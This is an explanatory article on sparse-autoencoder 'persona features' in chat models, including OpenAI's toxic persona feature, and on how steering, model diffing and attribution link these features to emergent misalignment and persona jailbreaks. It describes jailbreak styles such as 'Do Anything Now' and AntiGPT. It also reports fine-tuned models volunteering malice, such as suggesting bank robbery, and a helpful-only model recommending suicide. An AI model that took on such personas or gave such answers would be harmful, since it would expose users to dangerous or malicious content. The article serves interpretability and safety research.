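# Persona features linked to harmful or jailbroken output in chat models

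## Features, personas, refusal and jailbreaks

A persona feature is a pattern inside a language model that becomes active when the model reads or writes in the voice of a certain kind of character, such as a villain, a sarcastic adviser or a helpful assistant. Researchers find these patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits the model's internal activity into many separate parts. Much of the work goes back to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They found several persona features in GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, including one they named the toxic persona feature. Persona features matter for safety because some become active under jailbreaks (prompts written to get forbidden output from a model), and because researchers can make a model's answers more or less malicious by changing the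 features' strength. Researchers still disagree about how much harmful output depends on these features.

### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Later layers work only from these values, so changing them can change what the model writes.

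The individual numbers rarely mean anything that a person can read. Interpretability researchers therefore start from two assumptions: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (a particular mix of all the numbers), and only a few concepts are in play at any one token. An SAE turns those assumptions into a procedure. The version that OpenAI uses comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and it works in two steps. An encoder scores every entry of a learned dictionary against the activation, then keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

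z = TopK( W (a − b) )

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few entries that survived:

a ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

The activation is a, and b is a learned constant vector of the same length that serves as a starting point. W is the encoder's matrix of weights. The sparse code is z, and its entry zᵢ is the strength of feature i at this token. The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The sum runs over the whole dictionary, but nearly every term is zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimize the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, without using labels. A "feature" is therefore only an entry in this dictionary, with its strength and direction, and any name attached to it is a later human interpretation.

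Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using about 136 billion tokens of text like the model's original training data. The SAE has about 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 (about 0.003%) can be active on a token. They then applied the same SAE to the finished chat model, assuming that the concepts that matter for its behaviour had already formed in the base model. This assumption is reasonable, since Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite several studies in which SAEs trained on a base model typically worked well on the chat version.

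A feature with a zero in the code may still be weakly present, because the SAE keeps only the 64 highest-ranked features. The reconstruction is also only approximate. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's ability to predict text fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The SAE therefore misses a good deal of what the model uses, so an explanation of a behaviour in terms of features may be incomplete.

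### Steering and ablation

Watching a feature become active shows a correlation. To test whether it does anything, researchers intervene while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

a′ = a + α d

The vector d can be a feature's direction or come from another method, and the number α sets the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the direction. Wang and colleagues steer at every token and measure strength relative to the typical size of an activation at that layer. In their first pass over candidate features they used 0.4, so the added vector was four-tenths as long as a typical activation, which is a heavy push along a single direction. Too heavy a push produces garbled text, so for the features they kept, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. OpenAI's *Toward understanding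 and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, notes that adding one vector can be a "blunt instrument" compared with training, which can change a model more subtly.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution or resets it to a baseline. The formula follows directly from the decoder's sum:

a′ = a − (zᵢ − c) dᵢ

Setting c to zero removes the feature's contribution entirely, while setting it to another value, such as the feature's average strength on ordinary text, holds the feature at that level. The rest of the activation is unchanged, including the part that the SAE could not reconstruct. For a direction that did not come from an SAE, researchers do the equivalent by subtracting the activation's component along that direction.

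Negative steering and ablation test different things. Ablating a feature to zero changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, while negative steering subtracts the same amount at every token and can push the activation well past the point where the feature is off. If ablating a feature stops a behaviour, that is evidence that the model relied on the feature. If negative steering stops the behaviour, the feature may have been responsible, or the steering may have blocked some other route to the same output.

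### The assistant and other characters

We would expect chat models to have character-like features because of how developers train them. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Much of that text is people talking, and predicting how a speech, a forum quarrel or a villain's monologue continues requires some internal model of who is talking. Marks and colleagues compare the pre-trained model to an author who can write as many characters, each with consistent traits and manner, and they call these characters personas.

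Because pre-training alone does not yield a dependable product, developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an "assistant", adjusting it so that the assistant's turns become more helpful, accurate and harmless. A chatbot's reply is the model's continuation of such a dialogue, written as this default character. The model can still write as other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three openly available chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from *consultant* and *lawyer* to *ghost* and *hive*, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. Another model judged how fully each answer took on the role. When a role resembled the assistant's own work, the models often adopted it only partly. For example, a model told to be a lawyer would typically say that it was a language model that could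 help with legal questions. In other answers, the models took on the character completely and did not mention being an AI.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the assistant character explains. On one view, the underlying network has goals of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. On another, it is closer to a simulator with no stake in what its characters want. The experiments on persona features require only that the model represents characters internally and that these representations affect what it writes, so they do not depend on which view is right.

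### Refusal training and jailbreaks

During post-training, chat models see examples of safety-related questions and refusals, and learn to decline certain requests, such as for help with a ransomware attack. Earlier work ties much of this behaviour to a single direction in the model's activations, called the refusal direction. OpenAI keeps a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, without this training, for internal tests. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the post-training data and then rewarded the model for answering every query.

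Some jailbreaks try to get round that training by changing the apparent purpose of the request, for instance by presenting a question about a dangerous procedure as research for a history paper or material for a novel. Persona jailbreaks instead give the model a character without the assistant's limits and then make the request. Wang and colleagues sorted a large collection of jailbreak prompts and counted a prompt as a persona jailbreak if it told the model to adopt an unusual and transgressive persona and described that persona in detail. The two types can overlap, since a request for fiction can become a request to speak as one of its characters.

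Some persona jailbreaks redefine the assistant as an unrestricted version of itself, as in the widely copied "Do Anything Now" prompts. Others cast the model as a person with a motive for giving the harmful answer, such as a violent extremist. The two kinds may not activate the same features.

Persona instructions can be very effective jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 pairs of persona instruction and harmful question from an existing dataset that covers 44 categories of harm. Their three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the same sort of question without it. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200, so grading errors can't explain the gap. However, these were mid-sized open models, and none was recent by late 2026, so the rates may be quite different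 for newer systems.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence on persona features comes from experiments that involve no jailbreak. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code made it malicious on subjects unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per domain, and found that correct answers in the same domains did not cause it. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as uneven across the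 questions used to test for it. It also depends on what the training data imply about the speaker. Marks and colleagues report that the same insecure code causes no broad misalignment if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Their explanation is that a programmer who writes a flaw on request shows no sign of ill will.

### Complying with harm and volunteering it

Complying with a harmful request and offering malicious advice in answer to a harmless question both produce harmful output, but they are different behaviours, and researchers measure them with different tests. A model that explains how to do something dangerous because a user asked is showing the first behaviour, while one that suggests robbing a bank to someone who is short of money is showing the second.

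Jailbreak studies, such as that of Lu and colleagues, measure compliance by asking the model harmful questions and counting how often it gives a harmful answer. Studies of emergent misalignment use a misalignment score, which Wang and colleagues calculate from answers to 44 fixed questions (unrelated to the 44 harm categories). Ten concern health, and others are about political beliefs, boredom, or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Most have an innocent answer. A grader model rates each reply from 1 to 5 for how evil it is, and the score is the share of replies rated 4 or 5. In practice, these are replies that show an intent to harm or control people or that promote illegal or unethical acts. Because the questions rarely include a dangerous request, a model that would help with every such request could still score close to zero.

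The helpful-only GPT-4o comes near to being that case. Its developers had trained it to answer everything, including requests for cruel insults and for instructions for illegal acts, yet it scored 7%, and Wang and colleagues saw no general malice across the questions. The separation is not perfectly clean. About half of the bad replies recommended suicide to users who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their lives, which nobody had requested and which the researchers suspect was a side effect of the training to comply. Still, the failures stayed within a few narrow areas. When the researchers then fine-tuned this model on bad advice, it became broadly malicious, to about the same degree as the version with refusal training. Removing refusals had not produced the malice, and having them did not protect against it. (With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its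 own bad answers instead of showing it examples, the helpful-only models did come out worse.)

A persona jailbreak has a model write as an unrestricted character. The model might only stop refusing, or it might also take on the character's cruelty, even when answering questions that don't call for cruelty. An experiment in which steering a persona feature raises the misalignment score is evidence about the second possibility. Harmful requests are needed to test whether the same feature also makes the model give dangerous instructions when asked.

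## How researchers find and name a persona feature

Nobody can read through a dictionary of two million features, so researchers need a way to pick out the few that bear on a behaviour. Emergent misalignment makes this easier because, apart from its malicious output, a model is nearly the same before and after the fine-tuning that causes it. Researchers compare the two versions and examine the features whose activity differs, a method called model diffing.

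### Model diffing at OpenAI

Wang and colleagues ran the 44 questions behind the misalignment score through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and used the SAE to turn each activation into feature strengths. They averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens, leaving out the system message (the developer's standing instructions at the top of a conversation), and took the difference:

Δᵢ = (average of zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average of zᵢ before)

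They did this for nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the features by their average increase. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

To find the features that affected the answers, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength. They kept the 40 that made its answers most malicious and tried each at fifteen strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 of the size of a typical activation. They then selected the ten features that had the most effect while the text stayed coherent. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models made those models less malicious. The researchers tried to work out what the ten features stood for only after these tests.

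The ranking was a rough filter. The ten features on the final list ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so the nine features that rose most were all excluded. Features below the top 1,000 never had a steering test, and some might have passed.

The procedure also assumes that someone has already noticed the misbehaviour and has questions that bring it out. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues ranked the features again using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd, but two of the ten features fell out of the top 1,000. An auditor with only the training data would have had the toxic persona feature on a fairly short list, but would still have needed some measure of misbehaviour for the steering test.

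Researchers must also choose a baseline to compare the misaligned model with. If the baseline is the original model, the ranking will include features that rise after any fine-tuning on medical text, good or bad. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain. Even with this control, most of the 200 features that rose most seemed unrelated to alignment. Many tracked the structure of a conversation, the layout of the prompt or particular tokens. A feature's rank also did not correlate with how well it steered the model, so the method relies mostly on the steering test.

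### Arditi and Chen's comparison at one token

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, were pursuing a similar idea before they learned of OpenAI's work. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on bad medical advice. They gave each model the medical questions from the training set, both before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activation only at the last token before the assistant's answer begins. They chose this position because they had found that activations there contain a lot of information about the upcoming answer.

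Averaging over the questions gives one mean activation for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. The difference between them, Δ, is a vector that summarizes how fine-tuning moved the model at that point. Arditi and Chen compared it with the direction dᵢ of each of their SAE's 131,072 features:

cos(Δ, dᵢ) = (Δ · dᵢ) / (|Δ| |dᵢ|)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers ran further tests on the 200 features with the highest cosines.

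OpenAI's method uses the sparse code, but Arditi and Chen's comparison skips the encoder, so a feature can score highly even if the SAE would have set it to zero. The cosines are also small, ranging from 0.079 to 0.134 for the ten Llama features that Arditi and Chen eventually selected. The square of the cosine is the share of Δ's squared length that lies along the feature's direction, which is less than 2% even for the highest of the ten. Fine-tuning evidently moved the activations in many directions, and a persona feature is one small component of that change.

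The two teams also trained their SAEs quite differently:

| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the SAE | GPT-4o base model | Llama and Qwen chat models |
| Features | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Training text | Pre-training text only | About 70% pre-training text, 30% chat, 0.5% bad advice and insecure code |
| Amount of training text | 136 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
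| Tokens compared | All except the system message | The last one before the answer |
| Quantity compared | Average feature strength | Cosine with the change in mean activation |

Arditi and Chen included chat data because they expected the relevant features to be tied to the assistant character. In a preliminary check, they trained more SAEs for one layer of Llama on different data mixes, and the one trained only on pre-training text had substantially fewer features related to misalignment. OpenAI succeeded with pre-training text alone, but its SAE had 16 times as many features and was trained on over 200 times as much text, which may have made up for the missing chat data.

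As a first test of whether each feature affects the model's choices, Arditi and Chen wrote 32 multiple-choice questions, each with a decent option and a bad one, such as whether to keep the cash in a lost wallet. They steered with each feature and measured how far the model's probability shifted towards the bad option. This takes much less work than grading whole answers, though they point out that a feature that merely favours the letter A would also do well. The features with large effects clustered around layers 7 to 11 of Llama and layers 11 to 15 of Qwen, so they concentrated on Llama's layer 11 and Qwen's layer 15. From the top 200 features in each, they chose ten by hand, guided by the steering effects and by descriptions and relevance ratings from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

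Looking at only one token affects what a search can find. One of the ten Llama features is active just before a discriminatory quotation, for example on its opening quotation mark. Arditi and Chen suspect they found it because they measured just before the model responds, when "about to say" features should be strongest. Averaging over a whole conversation would favour features that stay active for long stretches, which may partly explain why OpenAI's list looks more like a list of characters and genres.

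The results were fairly consistent when Arditi and Chen repeated the training. They fine-tuned each model with three random seeds, and 145 of Llama's top 200 features and 158 of Qwen's were the same in all three runs. Many of the "bad" features also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and any further fine-tuning restores some of them. If that is right, a rise in one of these features is weak evidence of misalignment unless it exceeds the rise in a model fine-tuned on good data.

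### Attribution

A large change between two models may not cause the behaviour, and often there is no second model to compare. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that avoids both problems. It needs only one model that sometimes answers a prompt badly and sometimes well.

Ideally, a researcher would take each feature, reset the activation's component along its direction to an average value, and see how much less likely the bad answer became. That would take a separate run of the model for each feature and each answer. Attribution estimates the result for all the features from a single gradient (the rate at which one quantity changes with another):

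δ ≈ −(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the log-loss with respect to the activation. The log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the completion, so it rises as the completion becomes less likely. The first bracket measures how sensitive the log-loss is to movement along d, and the second measures how far the activation lies along d compared with the average.

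In an invented example, g · d = −0.02, so the loss falls by 0.02 for every unit added along d. The activation is also 5 units further along d than average, so (a − ā) · d = 5. The attribution is −(−0.02) × 5 = 0.1, which means that moving the activation back to the average would raise the loss by about 0.1. The completion would then be about 10% less likely, because its probability would be multiplied by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

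A feature might score well only because it helps the model write fluent English. To rule this out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the attribution for a good completion of the same prompt. Suppose that in the invented case the good completion has g · d = 0.01. The prompt is the same, so the second factor is still 5, and the attribution is −0.05. The difference is 0.1 − (−0.05) = 0.15, so the feature pushes the model towards the bad completion and away from the good one. The researchers average these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs, then take the 100 features with the highest averages.

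The score is high only when both factors are large. A feature that could produce the bad answer but is no more active than usual scores near zero, and so does an active feature with no influence on the answer. The researchers recommend using completions that the model itself produced, because the aim is to find what caused the answer and text from another source would not show that. The formula assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the current activation and the average, so it can be badly wrong when the loss curves or flattens out.

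Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on 35 pairs of completions from a model that had become malicious after training on wrong health information, and on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases they steered with the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by activation difference, then graded the new answers. The attribution list had more features that could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is expected, since attribution selects for an estimated effect on the answer and activation difference does not. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to grow when fine-tuning is broader, because more features will change for unrelated reasons. Two behaviours are a small sample, but the result is consistent with Vetter and colleagues' finding that ranking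 features by change does not predict steering.

### How a feature gets its name

To identify what a feature represents, researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages where the feature is strongest. Wang and colleagues did this for all ten of their features, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model. They gave five lines of evidence for calling #10 a toxic persona.

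The researchers began with the base model and an open collection of web pages. They summarized the passages that activated feature #10 most strongly as quotations from morally questionable characters. One is a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about shelling mansions. Another is an essay that presents holding German prisoners of war in Texas as a patriotic return of slavery. A third is a news item about an Australian award for sexist remarks, which quotes a slogan that makes light of rape.

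The researchers then examined the finished chat model's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million real conversations with chatbots. Feature #10 was most active on jailbreak prompts and the answers to them, and on passages that a user had described as offensive or controversial. In one conversation, the user sets up a careers adviser with no regard for ethics or law. In another, the user asks for offensive text to be made more offensive. A separate comparison found that #10 is more active on persona jailbreaks than on other kinds, which is the most direct evidence for calling it a "persona" feature.

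The fourth line of evidence comes from steering. When Wang and colleagues added the direction of #10 to GPT-4o's activations, the answers sounded like those of a comically evil character. In one example, the character used a free wish to ask for power over everyone's life and death.

For the fifth, they looked at the model's vocabulary. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens compares a feature's direction with the same vectors, which gives a rough idea of which words the feature makes more likely. For #10, the closest include "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault", but also "allot" and "freeing". The method is only approximate for a feature from the middle of the network, since later layers change the activation a great deal before the model chooses a token.

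Wang and colleagues concluded that #10 represents a simulated character with consistent traits and does not directly represent any single trait, mainly because it repeatedly appears where the text involves a distinct character.

The same approach can give one feature two different names. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, describes #-1, the feature whose activity falls most after training on bad advice. OpenAI's researchers first labelled it "explanatory content" based on web documents. After further tests on chat conversations, they called it the assistant persona feature, partly because it activates most strongly on the token that opens the assistant's turn. Both names may be accurate, because a model learning to write as a helpful assistant would probably reuse the feature it already had for writing helpful explanations.

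### Persona, tone or content

It is also unclear what #10 stands for. It might be a kind of character, a toxic tone that many characters share, a genre such as offensive humour, or harmful content regardless of who is speaking. The top examples would look much the same in each case, because toxic speech in ordinary text nearly always comes from a toxic speaker.

Harmful content alone seems the least likely explanation for feature #10. The top examples have no subject in common, and Wang and colleagues note that the strongest activation is often not on the most offensive words. Many of their ten features work this way, staying active over long stretches of a document without any obvious link to particular tokens. That suggests #10 tracks something about the passage as a whole, possibly the speaker's character.

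Feature #10 could also represent tone, and I think the examples fit that reading about equally well. The news item about sexist remarks is ordinary journalism, and the closest it comes to a toxic character is a slogan on a drinks holder. The request to make a text more offensive describes no character. The label "callous or abusive speech" would cover both, along with the airmen and the essay on Texas. The jailbreak comparison does less than it might to separate persona from tone, because a prompt that describes a transgressive persona in detail is likely to contain a lot of transgressive language. Wang and colleagues compared persona jailbreaks with other jailbreaks and with ordinary instructions, but not with prompts that assign a harmless character. If #10 did not activate when a model was asked to play a cheerful pirate, that would at least show that it does not represent role-play in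 general. Telling a villain from a villainous tone would take a further test, in which different characters speak the same words.

The other nine features on OpenAI's list make the tone and genre readings harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues' short descriptions of them are:

- **#89:** sarcastic advice that encourages reckless or unethical schemes
- **#31:** sarcasm and satire in reported speech
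- **#55:** sarcasm in fiction
- **#340:** "what not to do", the opposite of common sense
- **#274:** conflict in fan fiction
- **#401:** miscellaneous fiction and narration
- **#249:** understatement in fictional narratives
- **#269:** scathing reviews
- **#573:** first-person narrative

The researchers group #89, #31 and #55 as "sarcastic persona" features because in chat data all three are strongest when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic. But #31 may represent the idea of sarcasm more than a sarcastic character, because the writers of its web documents describe sarcasm without being sarcastic. One reports that a politician was "adopting a sarcastic tone", and another describes a football coach's sarcasm with interviewers. Several of the remaining features have names that are plainly genres, yet all ten features passed the same steering test, so passing it can't show that a feature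 represents a character.

In both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's experiments, the same feature had the highest attribution and steered more strongly than any other feature on either of their lists. It activates most on long political arguments and angry public commentary, and its closest vocabulary tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". They call it the "provocative" feature. Although nothing about it suggests a particular character, adding it raised misalignment by 53% in one experiment and undesirable agreement with the user by 40% in the other. Evidently, a style of rhetoric can push a model into malicious answers.

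Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated 23 features, all of which could induce misalignment. Some features were most active on documents about villains and domination, and their top documents came from only a few topics. The clearest example is a feature of Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model, that Vetter and colleagues call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" and consider similar to #10. Features related to sarcasm were active on documents with very different subjects that shared only a mocking or cynical manner. For some features, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents. The term "persona feature" is therefore too narrow to cover every feature found in these searches, although it may suit some of the strongest examples.

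A feature can respond strongly to a persona jailbreak without representing a persona. One of Arditi and Chen's Llama features is most active on "AntiGPT" prompts, which tell the assistant to behave as its own opposite. It is also active on text about opposites and antonyms in general, so their label, an "opposite" feature, is sensible. Someone who saw only the AntiGPT examples might have called it a rebel persona.

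The best way to separate the effect of character from that of wording is to keep the wording fixed, which none of the five lines of evidence for #10 does. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He generated each response once, then ran the model on it twice, with a system message that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He took the four main directions of that difference in each of four subject areas and combined them into a shared set of persona directions. He also built corresponding sets of directions for style and topic.

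Nadaf measured the overlap between sets of directions on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space and random sets score close to 0. The persona directions from different subject areas overlapped by 0.513 on average. The shared persona set overlapped with the style set by 0.182 and with the topic set by 0.097. So this model represents the speaker's character largely separately from style and topic, though with a stylistic component well above chance. This makes persona features more plausible, but the experiment covers one model and doesn't use an SAE, so it doesn't show whether #10 represents character, or style or topic.

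*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence against the view that a persona feature represents harmful content. It studies a model fine-tuned to have an "evil" character, using a direction that represents that character. Jailbreaks that matched the character produced high values along this direction, while direct malicious requests stayed near the baseline. However, the jailbreaks had succeeded and the direct requests had failed, so the direction might have tracked the model's readiness to comply. A fairer test would compare persona jailbreaks with other kinds of successful jailbreak.

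There is some evidence that misaligned models are not simply playing a toxic character, so "misaligned" and "in the toxic persona" may not mean the same thing. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 filled in a questionnaire on moral values while playing eight toxic characters. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness, but none of them reproduced the answers of the models fine-tuned on insecure code. Eight characters can't represent every toxic character a model might know, and the experiment didn't measure feature #10.

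Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that detectors built to recognize deception inside a model may instead pick up on villainous personas, role-play or negative sentiment, which often appear in the same texts as deception. Similarly, a persona detector may pick up on toxic language rather than a persona. For now, the safest description of #10 is that it is active on callous or abusive speech, especially when the text sets up a speaker who would talk that way. "Toxic persona" is a reasonable name for the feature, as long as readers don't take the name as proof that it represents a whole character.

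### The reliability of automatic labels

Most of these names started as a sentence written by another language model. Arditi and Chen gave Claude 16 passages for each feature, the eight that activated it most strongly in chat data and the eight that did so in pre-training text, and asked what they had in common. Because such labels describe a feature's strongest activations, they may be wrong about the weaker ones, which are usually far more numerous. The labels also depend on the text in the sample. If the chat data is full of jailbreaks, a feature for opposites can easily get a label about jailbreaks.

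The standard way to check a feature's label is to test whether it predicts where the feature will be active. One model writes a description of the feature, and a second model uses only that description to predict which new passages will activate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. The first model is given up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range, so that the description also takes weaker activations into account. The second model then classifies up to 50 active and 50 inactive passages from separate articles. A harder version of the test uses inactive passages in which a feature with a similar direction is active. For #10, these passages could come from the sarcasm features, and a label such as "offensive or mocking language" would probably fail on them even if it did well on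 random text.

Language models seem competent at the guessing. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better SAEs, GPT-5-mini's judgements matched those of humans 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74 between their scores. The model therefore applies a label much as a person would. A vague or misleading label can still go unnoticed if people and models misapply it in the same way.

Other recent work finds faults in both the labels and the scores. *DECODE* (2026) notes that the models that write explanations are prone to unfaithful ones, and that scoring features one at a time misses cases where an SAE splits one concept between two features. Each feature is active on an arbitrary half of the relevant terms, yet scores well on its own. This could matter for OpenAI's sarcasm features. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of these features were much more alike than those of random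 features, but not equivalent. This rules out exact duplicates, but it doesn't show that the model itself distinguishes "sarcasm in reported speech" from "sarcasm in fiction". The scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to choices in the pipeline, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the data used for scoring.

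Labels can also change from one study to the next. Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, so the two studies describe some of the same features. Claude's label for Llama feature 130649 is about grandiose and supremacist language in extremist rhetoric, propaganda and hate speech. Vetter and colleagues list it as "Propagandistic Praise". The two descriptions are compatible, but a researcher looking for hate speech might miss the feature if they saw only the second.

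Despite these problems, labels carry useful information. Vetter and colleagues used them to choose about 30 promising features per model, and compared these with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of features that had increased most. In three of the models, steering with the random features at the best strength for each produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. Most of the chosen features still had little effect, and only 25 of the 126 clearly induced misalignment.

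Researchers who choose features by label can miss relevant ones with dull names, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI steered first and read the examples afterwards, which let it find "first person narrative" and "miscellaneous fiction" among its ten strongest features. Few people looking for the source of malicious answers would have chosen either by its label.

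## What becomes active when a prompt asks for an unrestricted persona

Feature #10 got its name partly from a test on 30,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 from a public collection of jailbreaks found "in the wild" and 15,000 from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to separate the persona jailbreaks from the rest. For each prompt, they then recorded #10's highest activation on any token.

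The feature was most active on persona jailbreaks, less active on other jailbreaks and barely active on ordinary instructions. Its peak activation separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. That is a strong result for a single feature from an SAE trained without labels.

### How to read the AUROC

To use #10 as a detector, someone would have to choose a threshold and flag every prompt whose peak is above it. A lower threshold catches more persona jailbreaks (a higher hit rate) but also flags more of the other prompts (a higher false-alarm rate). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, known as the receiver operating characteristic, and the AUROC is the area under it. The same number also has a simpler meaning:

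AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the peak for a randomly chosen persona jailbreak, and s₋ is the peak for a randomly chosen prompt from the other group. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every persona jailbreak has a higher peak than every prompt from the other group. Suppose three persona jailbreaks have peaks of 9, 6 and 2, and three prompts from the other group have peaks of 3, 1 and 0. The persona jailbreak has the higher peak in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. In OpenAI's test, the persona jailbreak had a higher peak than the other kind of jailbreak in about 93 pairs out of 100, counting ties as half.

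The AUROC doesn't depend on how common persona jailbreaks are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is a persona jailbreak, and a threshold on #10 catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of all other prompts. These rates are invented, but they are compatible with an AUROC of 0.96. Among 100,000 prompts, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 persona jailbreaks and also flag 4,995 of the other 99,900 prompts. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, less than 2%, would be correct.

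For half of the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the detector could flag only about 0.09% of the other prompts. We can't tell from the AUROC whether any threshold achieves that, because it depends on only a small part of the ROC curve, at the far left. Wang and colleagues ran the test to work out what #10 represents, so they didn't need a practical threshold. Anyone monitoring real traffic with the feature would need one, and would probably treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely at a prompt rather than to block it.

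Prompt length may explain some of the separation. A peak is a maximum over tokens, so a longer prompt has more chances to reach a high value, and describing a persona in detail makes a prompt longer. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison between prompts of similar length. Length should affect the comparison with other jailbreaks less than the comparison with Alpaca's instructions, but a prompt counted as a persona jailbreak only if it described the persona in detail, which would favour long prompts in both comparisons.

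The test also didn't include harmful requests without a jailbreak. Many of the other jailbreaks presumably ask for forbidden material too, so their lower peaks suggest that a harmful subject alone doesn't fully activate #10. A direct comparison with plain harmful requests would be better evidence.

### Jailbreak-related features in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen found comparable features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their evidence is of a different kind. They ran each model on 500,000 samples of chat and 500,000 samples of pre-training text, and kept the 20 samples of each type that activated each feature most. These are the features on their lists that come closest to persona jailbreaks:

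| Feature | Where it is most active |
|---|---|
| Llama 87027, "evil persona" | "Do Anything Now" prompts that tell the model to be evil |
| Llama 33274, "opposite" | "AntiGPT" prompts, and opposites in general |
| Llama 78960, "uncensored" tone | Casual, chatty replies written as if by an assistant with no safety limits |
| Llama 127533, discriminatory speech | The token just before a discriminatory quotation |
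| Llama 117666, procedures | Step-by-step instructions, especially harmful ones presented as a villain's monologue |
| Qwen 89766, "fictional villain" | Villains in fiction, such as Sauron, and their evil aims |

A single "Do Anything Now" prompt can combine permission to ignore the rules, a wicked character and a breezy way of talking. Llama seems to have partly separate features for these. The examples for the "evil persona" feature are the versions of the prompt that ask for evil, and they give no reason to think that removing the assistant's limits alone would activate the feature as strongly. Llama may represent an unrestricted assistant differently from a malicious one.

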